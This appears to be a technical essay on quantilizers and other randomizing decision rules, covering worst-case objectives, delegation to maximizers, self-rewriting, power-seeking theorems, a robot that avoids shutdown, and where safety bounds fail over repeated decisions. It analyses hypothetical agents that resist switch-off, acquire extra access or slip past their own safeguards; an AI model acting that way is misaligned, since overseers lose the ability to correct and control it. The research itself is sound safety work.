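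The quantilizer is one end of a family in this class. The members differ in how they measure the distance between U and the true function V. One takes the size of the error at each action, raises it to a power p, averages over γ, and then takes the p-th root. At p = 1 this is the plain average from before. Higher powers give large errors more weight, so the adversary can't concentrate its damage as much. Diffractor's result is that the optimal distribution multiplies the base probability of each action by

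(U(x) − b)^(p−1)

if U(x) is above a cutoff b, and by 0 otherwise, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the cutoff in the four-action example is 6, so a is 4 above it and b is 2 above it. At p = 1 the exponent is 0 and the agent takes them equally often, as a quantilizer does. At p = 2 it takes a twice as often as b, and at p = 3 four times as often. At p = 11 it takes b about one time in a thousand. In the limit, no action's value can be off by more than ε, so spreading out offers no protection and the agent takes the best action that γ includes. (Holding the cutoff at 6 requires a different ε for each p.)

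*Infrafunctions Proofs* fully derives the penalty for each p but argues for the optimal distribution only to what it calls "a physics level of rigor". It argues that a small amount of probability must be worth the same everywhere the agent has put some, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability from one place to another. For p = 1, filling the caps gives a complete proof.

### Maximizing over a restricted set

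Another theorem in *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* comes closest to the critic's claim that every such agent is actually a maximizer. It concerns selection rules, which take a scoring function f and return an option. The theorem depends only on the score the rule achieves on each f, not on how the rule works. It requires four properties.

1. Adding a constant to f adds that constant to the score.
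2. Multiplying f by a non-negative number multiplies the score by it.
3. The score on f + g is at most the score on f plus the score on g.
4. If f is never positive, neither is the score.

Any rule with these properties scores exactly as well as an agent that maximizes the expected value of f over some set of distributions that doesn't depend on f. A commenter pointed out that the last property holds automatically for any rule that returns an option, and asked whether the theorem also covers rules that return a distribution. It does if the score is the expected value of f under that distribution, because the proof uses only the scores.

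The quantilizer meets the theorem's conditions. Its score on f is the mean of f over the top fraction q of actions, ranked by f. Adding a constant or rescaling doesn't change the ranking, so those properties hold, and a mean of numbers that are never positive is never positive. The remaining property is that the score on f + g is at most the sum of the scores on f and g. It holds because whatever distribution the quantilizer uses for f + g satisfies the caps, so its expected f is no higher than the best the caps allow for f, and likewise for g. The restricted set in the theorem is the set of all distributions with P(x) ≤ γ(x)/q, the same set as in Taylor's result describing the quantilizer.

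The random chooser with a fixed threshold fails the first property. With t = 5, it scores about 7.67 on the four actions. If the designer adds 4 to every utility, the utilities become 14, 12, 9 and 5, so all four actions pass and the score is 10 instead of the required 11.67. An aspiration policy also fails, because its target stays the same after the shift. Softmax, the noisy rule that makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its utility, fails on rescaling. With utilities of 1 and 0 and a noise level of 1, it scores 0.73. Doubling the utilities also makes the better option more likely, so the score rises to 1.76 instead of 1.46.

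Diffractor jokingly named this the Crappy Optimizer Theorem, warned readers not to read too much into it, and advised them to look for ways in which their favorite rule violates the assumptions. Caution is warranted even when a rule satisfies them, because the set it maximizes over may be small. An agent that always takes c, whatever its utility function, has all four properties, but its restricted set contains a single distribution. The same is true of the quantilizer with q = 1, whose set contains only γ. As q falls, the caps rise and the set grows, so the agent's utility function has more influence on what it does.

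### The other designs as worst cases

The random chooser and the aspiration policy also have worst-case objectives, and theirs are simpler than the quantilizer's. An agent that maximizes min(E[U], t) is maximizing its worst-case expected utility when the true utility function could be either U or a constant t. Raising E[U] above t does not improve the worst case, because the worst case is then the constant.

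The aspiration policy's objective for a target T is −|E[U] − T|. This is the worst case over the utility functions U − T and T − U, meaning the lower of their two expected values, as in the example with a target of 5.

| Design | Functions the adversary can choose | Can a mixture score higher than all its parts? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility maximizer | U | no |
| Threshold t on expected utility | U or the constant t | no |
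| Aspiration policy, target T | U − T or T − U | yes |
| Quantilizer | every V within an average distance ε of U | yes |

The "no" for the threshold rule means that its objective allows randomizing but never scores it higher than the best single action. A mixture's expected utility can't exceed that of its best action, and capping both at t doesn't change that. The objective also allows mixtures that the random chooser would never produce. With t = 5, choosing a and d with equal probability gives an expected utility of 5.5, which earns the maximum score of 5. The random chooser never takes d, because it checks each action against the threshold separately.

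### People who randomize on purpose

Economists arrived at scores for whole distributions for a different reason. People often give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and some seem to do so deliberately. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which people changed their answers even when they knew they were being asked the same question three times in a row. The paper traces the idea of deliberate randomization to Mark Machina, who noted in 1985 that it makes sense for someone whose preferences over lotteries are convex. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, call preferences convex if a person who likes x at least as much as y also likes any mixture of the two at least as much as y. They add that such preferences can arise when someone has several utility functions in mind and chooses cautiously.

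Suppose an agent decides on behalf of two people and scores each lottery by the lower of their two expected utilities. Option x gives the first person 4 and the second 0, y does the reverse, and z gives each of them 1. The agent tosses a fair coin between x and y, because this gives each person 2 on average. If y is no longer available, the agent always takes z, since any chance of x would lower the second person's expected utility. Removing y therefore cuts the probability of x from 1/2 to 0.

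This violates regularity. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that their model must produce such a violation unless the agent randomizes only when it is indifferent, so no random utility model can reproduce the choices of an agent that strictly prefers to randomize.

The quantilizer with a rescaled base distribution also violates regularity, but it isn't a deliberate randomizer of this kind, at least if utility measures something like profit. The agents in *Deliberately Stochastic* look for the best lottery over outcomes and never accept one when a plainly better one is available. A sure 10 is plainly better than an even chance of 10 or 8, yet the quantilizer with q = 1/2 accepts the gamble. Randomizing makes sense for the quantilizer only because U might be wrong, in which case the sure 10 might not be better.

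Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, come closer to this motive. Their agent maximizes expected utility minus a penalty for each probability, and the penalty rises increasingly fast as the probability grows. With two options of utility 1 and 0, and a penalty of p² for choosing an option with probability p, the agent chooses the better option three quarters of the time. They show that this behavior corresponds to an agent that is unsure of its true utility function and randomizes to guard against an adversarial Nature.

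Their result bears on Diffractor's open question about what kind of uncertainty would make an agent use softmax. Softmax maximizes E[U] plus η times the entropy of P, where P is the agent's probability distribution over actions, entropy measures how spread out that distribution is, and η sets the amount of noise. Suppose an adversary publishes a forecast r of what the agent will do and adds η log(1/r(x)) to the utility of each action x. Actions forecast as more likely get smaller bonuses, so the adversary minimizes the average bonus by forecasting P exactly. The average bonus then equals η times the entropy of P, so the agent benefits from randomizing because it becomes harder to predict.

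One could write the quantilizer in the same form by setting the cost of probability to zero up to the cap γ(x)/q and to infinity beyond it. But this cost depends on the action and, if the designer rescales the base distribution, on the menu. Fudenberg and colleagues warn that their additive form rules nothing out if the cost can depend on both without restriction. In their standard model, the cost depends only on the probability, and two options that are equally likely on one menu are equally likely on every menu that includes both. The quantilizer breaks this rule. It takes a and b equally often from the full menu, but takes a twice as often as b when d is removed.

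### Counting bits

Another argument is that quantilizing hardly differs from maximizing with a short output. According to this argument, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ and a perfect optimizer limited to about n bits of output each perform at least as well as the other, give or take a constant number of bits. Quantilizers would then offer nothing beyond limiting an AI's output, an older proposal that many researchers found inadequate.

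There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ strategies of up to n bits, so if the base distribution spreads a fair share of its probability over them, the best one has a base probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ for some modest constant c. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ then takes either this strategy or one that scores at least as well.

For the other direction, a pseudorandom generator can draw a long numbered list of strategies from the base distribution. About one in 2ⁿ of them belongs to the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ, so the first such strategy probably appears within a few times 2ⁿ entries. The optimizer can specify it by its number, which takes a few more than n bits, plus a fixed number of bits for the program that generates the list. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and n is 10, the quantilizer's expected utility is 1 − 1/2048. The best of 2,047 random draws has the same expected utility, and 11 bits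 are enough to specify which draw it is.

The weak point is the assumption that the base distribution resembles a random string of bits that a computer reads as a strategy, so that every short strategy is reasonably likely. A distribution copied from human behavior is nothing like this. A harmful plan might take only forty bits to write down and still have a base probability far below 2⁻⁴⁰ because no one would carry it out. An optimizer limited to forty bits could choose that plan, while the corresponding quantilizer would almost never do so. The constant can also be a problem in the opposite direction. The optimizer needs a model of human behavior to number the strategies drawn from it, and if that model has to fit into the optimizer's output, the "constant" could run to billions of bits.

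The argument also compares agents only by their scores under U. Two agents with the same expected U can differ greatly in how often they take actions that U overrates, and that difference is the reason for quantilizing. A narrower claim about bits holds for every base distribution. A quantilizer multiplies no action's probability by more than 1/q, so its KL divergence from the base distribution is at most log₂(1/q) bits, or about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1.

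### Whether any of these is a utility over outcomes

Only the description with caps uses a utility function over outcomes, and without the caps it wouldn't explain why the agent randomizes. The worst-case objective explains this without caps, but it isn't a utility function over outcomes, because it can rank a mixture of actions above every action in the mixture.

The worst-case value doesn't even define a preference over lotteries, because the possible errors are attached to actions rather than outcomes. Suppose the example has a fifth action that tosses a fair coin between the outcomes of a and b, and all five actions have base probability 1/5. Always taking the new action gives the same lottery over outcomes as taking a and b with probability 1/2 each. With ε = 1.5, however, the worst-case value is 9 − 7.5 = 1.5 for the new action and 9 − 3.75 = 5.25 for the mixture.

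No single utility function explains the worst-case agent's choices across menus, even on the critic's best remaining argument, which appeals to the adversary's reply. On any one menu, the agent takes only actions that maximize an ordinary capped function, which could serve as its utility function, but the cap changes with the menu. When ε = 0.75, the cap on the full menu is 7.5, so a and b are equal and the agent takes both. On the menu of a and b alone, the cap is 8.5, so a is worth 8.5 and b is worth 8, and the agent takes only a. The same conflict between menus ruled out a single utility function for the quantilizer with a fixed q.

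Saying that an agent maximizes some worst-case objective also tells us little, because any distribution over actions maximizes one. Take the distribution that chooses d nine times in ten and a otherwise, and suppose we score every distribution by how close it is to this one. The score is concave, so it is the worst case over some set of functions, and only the chosen distribution maximizes it. This is Shah's construction applied to distributions instead of histories. The quantilizer's objective tells us more because a designer can write it down from U, γ and ε before seeing what the agent does, and the agent's behavior can then prove the designer wrong.

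## Whether such agents would still build maximizers or seek power

An agent that isn't a maximizer can still build one. It might launch a program that pursues its utility function without restraint, or rewrite its own code so that it always takes the best action. It might also gather resources or resist being switched off, as many writers expect maximizers to do. These dangers depend on which actions the agent's rule makes likely, and they can remain even when no utility function over outcomes fits the agent exactly.

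### Delegating to a maximizer

Suppose the four-action menu gains a fifth action, m, which launches a program that maximizes U. The program will find strategies that the agent missed, so m has an expected utility of 12. The random chooser with threshold 5 now has four acceptable actions and takes m a quarter of the time. Raising the threshold makes this worse, since the agent takes m half the time at t = 9 and always at t = 11. If the menu contains 97 slightly different versions of this program and the agent counts each as a separate action, it launches one of them 97% of the time even at t = 5.

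An agent that maximizes the expected value of min(U, 5) can have a reason to delegate to a maximizer. If its own best plan has a 99 percent chance of reaching a utility of 5 and otherwise gets 0, while a maximizer would have a 99.9 percent chance, the agent always delegates. An agent that chooses at random among options with an expected utility of at least 4.9 would accept both and delegate only half the time.

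MIRI acknowledges that maximizing can be a very effective way to satisfice, but replies that it need not be an effective way to quantilize. A quantilizer also ranks m first, but the base distribution limits how likely it is to choose m. If all the actions that create a maximizer have total base probability β, a q-quantilizer takes one of them with probability at most β/q, however high they score. For example, if one human-like action in a million creates a maximizer, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000. Splitting m into 97 variants doesn't change this bound unless the designer gives the variants more total base probability than m had.

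This reply works only if β is much smaller than q. A commenter on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* doubts that it will be, because simple distributions over policies don't clearly separate the policies that create optimizers from the rest. Policies that create optimizers could then make up most of the probability at the top of the ranking. For example, a base distribution copied from programmers would include people who write and run optimization software at work. Most of that software is harmless, but ranking by expected utility favors the most powerful programs.

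The table shows how often a quantilizer delegates if every action that creates a maximizer outscores every action that doesn't.

| q | β = 1 in 1,000,000 | β = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |

In the bottom right corner, the quantilizer always delegates, although people do so only one time in a thousand. A designer who lowers q to get better performance therefore also weakens the protection against delegation.

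The same commenter points out that the error bound behind the worst-case objective, if true, would rule out the harmful cases. Suppose the average error under γ is at most 0.005, and a policy that creates an optimizer has a true utility 1,000 below its stated utility. That policy has a base probability of at most 5 in a million, so a 0.1-quantilizer follows it at most one time in 20,000. This also holds for long tasks if the agent chooses a complete policy at the start, or if it samples each action from the same distribution over policies, given its actions so far. The hard part is finding a base distribution for which the bound is true.

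To make that easier, the commenter suggests drawing simple, conservative boundaries around familiar situations and policies. Outside them, the imagined adversary could lower the agent's utility much further, so the agent would have a reason to stay inside. Simple boundaries would also need few examples to learn. But if the objective scores what happens in the world, the agent has an incentive to stop people from taking the world across a boundary. An objective that scores only the agent's policies mostly avoids this problem but makes it harder for the agent to work out, as it goes along, that building a particular optimizer would be a bad idea.

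Another participant imagined a narrower base distribution, limited to what people do in a restricted setting through a particular interface. People aren't quantilizers, so this distribution wouldn't include an agent's choice to stop being one, but it could still include building a successor. If people built quantilizers and plain optimizers equally often, this participant saw no reason for a quantilizer to prefer building another quantilizer, since the plain optimizer would score higher. The first commenter replied that limiting the distribution to behavior already known to be safe would probably restrict the agent's abilities too much.

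### Removing the randomness

The standard argument that an agent won't keep choosing at random is that it can raise its expected U by removing the randomness. Over a hundred decisions, the quantilizer with q = 1/2 would gain a total of 100 in expected U by rewriting itself to always take action a. As Diffractor explains in *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, this objection applies to every design that relies on an agent sampling actions it considers worse than the best one. The more capable the agent becomes, the more easily it can remove the sampling.

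The argument assumes that the agent judges changes to itself by their expected U. Random choosers and quantilizers don't do this if they choose changes to themselves by the same rule as other actions, but that gives the random chooser little protection against becoming a maximizer. Suppose rewriting itself as a maximizer is always one of four acceptable actions. The agent does it with probability 1/4 at each decision, and the resulting maximizer has no reason to change back. After ten decisions, the chance that the agent still randomizes is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6 percent.

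A quantilizer's chance of rewriting itself is again at most β/q, where β is now the base probability of doing so. If this limit is one in 10,000 per decision, the agent will almost certainly still be a quantilizer after ten decisions, but after 10,000 the limit guarantees only a 37 percent chance of this. One participant in the discussion of Diffractor's essay raised the extreme case of a base distribution in which the agent always rewrites itself into something else. A quantilizer with that base distribution would always do the same.

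An agent that maximizes the worst-case objective has a reason to keep its randomness. With an error bound of 1.5, taking a and b equally often guarantees 6, while always taking a guarantees only 4. The rewrite that gains 100 in expected U is therefore a mistake by the agent's own standard.

But if the agent applies its objective from scratch after each toss, it will keep tossing forever and never act. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide between a and b, and the coin selects b. Taking b guarantees only 2, because the adversary can lower the value of b by 6, while tossing again guarantees 6. If the coin had selected a, taking it would have guaranteed only 4, so the agent would have tossed again then too.

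Diffractor's solution is to update the objective to account for the other ways things could have gone. For each utility function that might be the true one, the agent multiplies the value of what it does now by the probability of reaching this point, then adds the value of what it would have done in the other branches, weighted by their probabilities. It then considers the lowest total across these utility functions.

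In the example's other branch, the coin selects a and the agent takes it. The adversary does the most damage by lowering either a from 10 to 4 or b from 8 to 2.

| Choice after the coin selects b | Total if a is worth only 4 | Total if b is worth only 2 | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take b | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Toss again and obey the result | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Take a | 4 | 10 | 4 |

For instance, if a is worth only 4, taking b gives a total of (1/2 × 4) + (1/2 × 8) = 6. The agent does best by taking the action the coin selected.

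Diffractor's dynamic consistency theorem generalizes this to any environment, any history the agent might observe, and any fixed behavior in the other branches. If the agent optimizes the updated objective after that history, its overall policy scores at least as well by the original objective as it would if the agent had switched to any other objective. The table shows why. Each guaranteed value is the original score of a whole plan, including the branch that didn't happen, so the best way to continue also completes the best plan. The agent therefore gains nothing by replacing its objective with plain U.

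The drawback is that the agent has to know what it would have done in branches that never happened, because the right action after a given coin result depends on this. If it would have taken b even when the coin selected a, then taking b now would amount to always taking b, which guarantees only 2. It should take a instead, which again guarantees 6.

Diffractor calls this dependence undesirable. An expected utility maximizer can forget about branches that have become impossible, but this agent has to remember or recompute its plans for them. In a long task, these branches could vastly outnumber the situations that actually arise. The agent may also accept a result that is bad by one possible utility function because it would have done well by that function in another branch, which doesn't help someone who has to live with the bad result.

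The theorem covers agents that pursue the worst-case objective, not programs that only rank actions by U and sample from the top. The commenter who raised the problem of ordinary policies that create optimizers also questions whether the theorem addresses the most important kind of stability. To the commenter, stability means that an agent almost never gets around its own safeguard, for example by building an optimizer that doesn't randomize, rather than that it keeps the same objective as observations come in. A worst-case objective could still help with successors, because an agent that randomizes to guard against the worst case has a reason to build others that randomize the same way. For this to work, the objective must treat a successor's actions much like the agent's own, or treat unfamiliar situations as risky whoever causes them.

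A plain quantilizer has no such reason. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant doubt that a quantilizing agent would preserve its procedure when it improves itself or builds new agents. They also mention that existing results on when an agent can trust its future self apply to limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers that aim for a threshold. These results don't solve the delegation problem for an agent that chooses randomly among acceptable actions, because a maximizing successor would also meet the threshold.

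### Keeping options open

Suppose a robot stands at a junction. If it turns left, staff switch it off. If it turns right, it can go on to sort parcels, clean floors or count stock. Turning right gives it more power, in the sense that it can still bring about more outcomes.

Suppose the four outcomes have utilities 10, 8, 5 and 1, in some order. There are 24 possible orders, each a different utility function, and shutdown gets each value in six of them. A maximizer turns left only if shutdown is worth 10, so it turns left under six utility functions and right under the other 18. The table gives the corresponding counts for other rules, using a uniform base distribution over the four outcomes for the quantilizers.

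| Rule | Left more likely | Equally likely | Right more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility maximizer | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Expected utility minimizer | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Random chooser, t = 5 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Quantilizer, q = 3/8 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/2 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The random chooser always accepts three of the four outcomes, so it chooses shutdown at most a third of the time, whichever utility function it has. Averaged over all 24 functions, every rule in the table chooses shutdown exactly a quarter of the time, because each rule treats the four outcomes alike. Randomizing changes which utility functions lead to shutdown and how reliably, but it doesn't make the robot any more likely on average to let people switch it off.

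Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version of this result. They call a decision rule retargetable if changing its parameters, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Whenever a utility function makes the maximizing robot turn left, swapping the utility of shutdown with that of any of the three jobs makes it turn right. Each function that favors left therefore produces three that favor right, and no two swaps produce the same function. If n such swaps exist, so that the larger set of options contains n copies of the smaller one, at least n times as many permutations favor the larger set as the smaller one.

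This is what "tend" means in the title *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. For every utility function, most of its permutations favor the side with more outcomes, or at least don't favor the other side. This doesn't estimate how likely a real system is to seek power, because designers don't pick a utility function by shuffling its values. When the utility function is right, randomizing can make the robot less obedient. If designers deliberately make shutdown worth 10, the maximizer always turns left, but the uniform quantilizer with q = 1/2 does so only half the time, and the random chooser with threshold 5 only a third of the time.

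The result holds for every rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. These rules include maximizers, minimizers, noisy maximizers, satisficers that choose at random, and agents that draw a few options at random and take the best. For quantilizers, Turner and Tadepalli prove the result only when the base distribution is uniform over the available lotteries. They conjecture that it also holds for other base distributions, as long as every option in the larger set has at least as much base probability as every option in the smaller one.

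A uniform distribution over outcomes is very different from a uniform distribution over movements, just as driving to a randomly chosen destination is different from turning the steering wheel at random. If a job required ten correct turns in a row, with two choices each time, a robot that turned at random would complete it about once in a thousand attempts. A quantilizer whose base distribution consisted of random turns would therefore start from a distribution that rarely completes such a job.

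Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the importance of reach with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple full of traps. An agent that aims for a particular screen after 1,000 steps will leave the first room under most reward functions, because far more screens are possible outside it. But the learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to find the way out, so no reward function based on the items it collects can train it to leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be easier to redirect and therefore more likely to produce agents that seek power. A base distribution in which the agent rarely leaves the first room would still be an obstacle to seeking power, even if the agent knew the way out.

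### A base distribution that favors compliance

Suppose the robot's base distribution comes from people who almost always go where staff tell them to. This distribution gives shutdown a probability of 0.97 and each of the three jobs 0.01. The count over the same 24 utility functions now depends on q.

| q | Left more likely | Equally likely | Right more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
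| 0.03 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 0 | 18 |

At q = 0.1, the three jobs together have a probability of at most 0.03/0.1 = 0.3, so the robot turns left at least 70 percent of the time under every utility function. The proof for uniform distributions doesn't apply here, because swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change their base probabilities. The conjecture doesn't apply either, because shutdown has more base probability than any of the jobs. But the base distribution matters less as q falls. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer always takes the best outcome, so the count is the same as for a maximizer.

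MIRI gives the same kind of answer to the worry that a very capable system would seize resources. If seizing control is very unlikely under the base distribution γ, a quantilizer is less likely to do it than a maximizer. The protection is weaker for ordinary ways of gaining power that people already use, such as saving money, making backups and asking for more computer access than they need. If 5 percent of the base distribution consists of actions that acquire extra access, and those actions all score in the top 10 percent, a 0.1-quantilizer will choose one of them half the time.

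How much this matters depends on how much power is dangerous. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that power-seeking theorems don't establish what the argument for catastrophe needs. Even if power helps with many goals, few agents may pursue it, and those that do may not pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He focuses on the original 2021 theorem and expects many of his objections to apply to later versions. His earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, lists Turner and Tadepalli's result among recent power-seeking theorems.

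Thorstad also notes that many arguments about power-seeking assume that AI systems optimize goals, which may not be true. Turner and Tadepalli's result doesn't need that assumption, but it still doesn't show that an agent that seeks some power would seek catastrophic power. In the robot example, turning right keeps more options open, but the robot gains only the chance to sort parcels or clean floors.

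His bank example also shows that a quantilizer whose utility function leaves out fairness and other people's welfare would be restrained only by a base distribution copied from people who hold those values and so rarely rob banks. A random chooser that gives all acceptable plans equal probability lacks this restraint. If its utility function omits the same values, it is as likely to choose a robbery that meets the threshold as any one honest plan that does.

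## What the safety guarantee says and when it fails

The case for a quantilizer's safety rests on comparing it with its base distribution. A q-quantilizer takes each action x with probability P(x) ≤ γ(x)/q. Let c(x) be the expected cost of x, and suppose no cost is negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ P(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(x)c(x).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of sampling from γ. The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of sampling from γ.

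To apply the bound to disasters, let c(x) be the probability that action x causes a disaster. If actions drawn from the base distribution cause a disaster once in a million decisions on average, a 0.01-quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. The proof does not depend on the utility function, so the bound holds however badly the designers specified that function. The bound also holds for every non-negative cost, including harms that nobody thought of.

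The bound doesn't rule out any action that the base distribution γ includes. The chance of extreme behavior depends on γ and q, though an introduction on LessWrong, *explained simply quantilizers*, describes it as minuscule. If people cause some harm in 2 percent of their decisions, the bound for a 0.01-quantilizer is 200 percent, so the agent might cause that harm every time.

### Thresholds and targets

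A random chooser can have the same kind of guarantee if it samples from the base distribution γ. Suppose it draws only from actions that score at least t, and these actions have total probability s under γ. It then chooses each such action x with probability γ(x)/s. This makes it a quantilizer with q = s, so its expected cost is at most 1/s times that of γ.

The designer chooses t, but s depends on the world. If half of traders' normal actions earn a profit of at least 5, a threshold of 5 gives a factor of 2. In a bad year, perhaps only one action in 100,000 earns that much, and the factor rises to 100,000 even though the program hasn't changed. A quantilizer's factor would stay the same, but its profits would fall. A designer who prefers a threshold could have the program estimate s from a sample and do nothing if the estimate is below one in 100. If the estimate is accurate, no action except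 doing nothing would then be more than 100 times as likely as under γ.

Choosing uniformly among acceptable actions has no such bound. If 100 plans are acceptable, the agent chooses each with probability 1 in 100. When one of those is a plan that people would choose only once in a billion decisions, the agent chooses it ten million times as often as they do.

An aspiration policy guarantees its expected total but does not limit the harm done in reaching it. Like the earlier mixture of a and d, it can meet its target and still crash the market more often than the base distribution does.

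### Repeated decisions

The bound covers one draw from the base distribution, but most agents make many decisions. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Taylor illustrated the problem with two rounds of a game in which the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The base distribution is uniform, and q is 1/8.

If the agent quantilizes each round separately, it always names numbers between 0.875 and 1. The base distribution puts both numbers in that range with probability 1/64. If only such pairs cause harm, the agent's expected harm is 64 times that of the base distribution, not 8 times.

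The agent could instead rank pairs of numbers by their total and sample uniformly from the top eighth, which are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Both numbers are at least 0.875 in one eighth of these pairs, so the expected cost is only 8 times that of the base distribution. The agent earns less, about 1.67 on average instead of 1.875.

With T separate decisions, the factor can reach q^−T. Ten decisions at q = 0.1 allow a factor of ten billion. To keep the overall factor at 10, the agent would need a q of about 0.79 for each of ten decisions, or about 0.998 for each of a thousand, at which point it would barely do more than imitate.

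Even a very mild quantilizer can cause serious harm this way. Suppose the operators of a plant check a pressure valve in 2 percent of their decisions, chosen independently, and the check scores lowest because it earns nothing. A 0.98-quantilizer never checks the valve and otherwise copies the operators, so no single decision looks unusual. But under the base distribution, a run of a thousand decisions without a check has a probability of about one in 600 million, and the quantilizer produces such a run every time.

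Quantilizing each decision separately is safe if the total cost is the sum of each decision's cost and earlier decisions don't change later ones. Each decision's cost is then at most 1/q times what it would be under γ, so the same bound holds for the total. This would cover a machine that wastes a little material on each part it makes, but not the valve, where the danger comes from never checking.

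Taylor gave an extreme example of harm that comes only from a combination of actions. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and its base distribution makes the two equally likely. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. If that program is a hostile AI, the result is a disaster, even though each trade had a probability of one half under the base distribution. Taylor didn't expect separate quantilizing to produce this sequence, but she pointed out that a rule which checks only the cost of individual trades would allow it. She left open whether some condition on costs would permit separate quantilizing while forbidding the hidden program.

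### Limiting time in each state

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed quantilal control, a partial fix for long tasks. It applies to Markov decision processes, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Kosoy assumes that the unknown penalty also depends on the state and adds up over time.

The agent compares how much time it would spend in each state with how much a trusted policy would spend there, giving later times less weight. It then maximizes

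average reward − η × (the highest ratio between the two shares of time).

The number η is the most that the stated rewards can overstate the true ones, on average, under the trusted policy. The objective is the same worst-case objective as before, with states in place of actions. The ratio compares shares of time spent in each state, not whole sequences of actions, so it isn't multiplied at every step.

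For example, suppose a robot can move freely between a workshop, a storeroom and a control room, which give rewards of 1, 2 and 10. The trusted policy spends 70, 29 and 1 percent of its time in them, and η is 0.2. The robot gets its best guarantee at a ratio of about 3.3, where it spends 3.3 percent of its time in the control room and the rest in the storeroom. Its average reward is then about 2.27, or about 1.6 after the worst possible penalty. A maximizer would always stay in the control room, which gives a ratio of 100 and a guarantee of −10.

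Kosoy proved that the agent can use a quantilal policy that depends only on the current state, as long as the weight on future rewards shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Ordinary optimal policies can also depend only on the current state, but a quantilal policy may have to randomize. A computer can find one in polynomial time, so quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization here. In general, no simple rule like sampling from the top tenth describes the policy.

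The repair depends on what the designer includes in a state. If the state of the trading program is only the current price, the penalty can't depend on the recorded trades, and the guarantee doesn't cover the hidden program. Adding the record to the state solves this in principle, but there are 2^1,000,000 possible records of a million trades. For the valve, adding the time since the last check would be enough, but the designer has to know that it matters.

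### Effects that cancel out

The base distribution might look safe only because its harms and benefits cancel out. MIRI reports that quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Taylor worried that small actions can have large consequences through long chains of events. For example, a person who leaves home a minute late might cause an accident or avoid one.

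People can't predict these consequences, so to them each action has an expected side effect of about zero. A much more capable agent might predict them, and would then see the same actions as either very good or very bad. Suppose half of them have a side effect worth 1,000 and the other half −1,000, compared with doing nothing. The side effects of imitating people average zero, but the expected harm, which ignores the benefits, is 500. The bound for a 0.1-quantilizer is then 5,000, which is useless because no action does more than 1,000 in harm.

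Whether the quantilizer does harm depends on how its ranking relates to the side effects. If the two are unrelated, the good and bad effects still cancel among the top tenth. But if the most profitable actions tend to come at someone else's expense, the top tenth might consist entirely of harmful ones. The agent would then lose 1,000 per decision while its base distribution broke even.

MIRI mentions a variant called targeted-impact quantilization, which requires low impact only in a restricted domain. The variant could keep the bound useful inside that domain, but it loses the protection against harms nobody thought of.

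### Errors in both directions

In these cases, unlike the original setting, the stated utility can be too low as well as too high. Carey worked out when quantilizing is still the best response. He splits the true utility into the stated utility and an implicit reward, which is everything the designers left out. The implicit reward can be positive or negative, but it averages at least −k over human demonstrations. The strategy with the best guarantee depends on how large the implicit reward of a single action can be.

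| Implicit reward of each action | Best strategy | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|
| At most c, with no lower limit | quantilize | average stated utility − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | maximize or imitate, whichever guarantees more | highest stated utility − c, or average under γ − k |
| No limit in either direction | imitate | average under γ − k |

The first row with c = 0 is the case of hidden costs alone, where q = 1/2 guarantees 6 in the four-action example with k = 1.5. If actions can also have hidden benefits of up to 2, an adversary can raise b, c and d by 2 each and lower a by 12, which keeps the average change at −1.5. The guarantee at q = 1/2 then falls to 4, below the 5 guaranteed by q = 3/4 and the 4.5 guaranteed by imitation. Once the hidden benefits can exceed 3.5, imitation has the best guarantee.

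Hidden benefits make quantilizing riskier because the cap limits only how much more often the agent takes an action than humans do. The agent can still drop an action altogether, and the actions it drops may be the ones whose hidden benefits made human behavior acceptable on average.

If the implicit reward has a lower limit but no upper limit, the agent has less reason to spread its choices across actions. Suppose a looks worth 10, b looks worth 8, and no action is more than 3 worse than it looks. Always taking a guarantees 7, while splitting evenly between a and b guarantees an average of 6.

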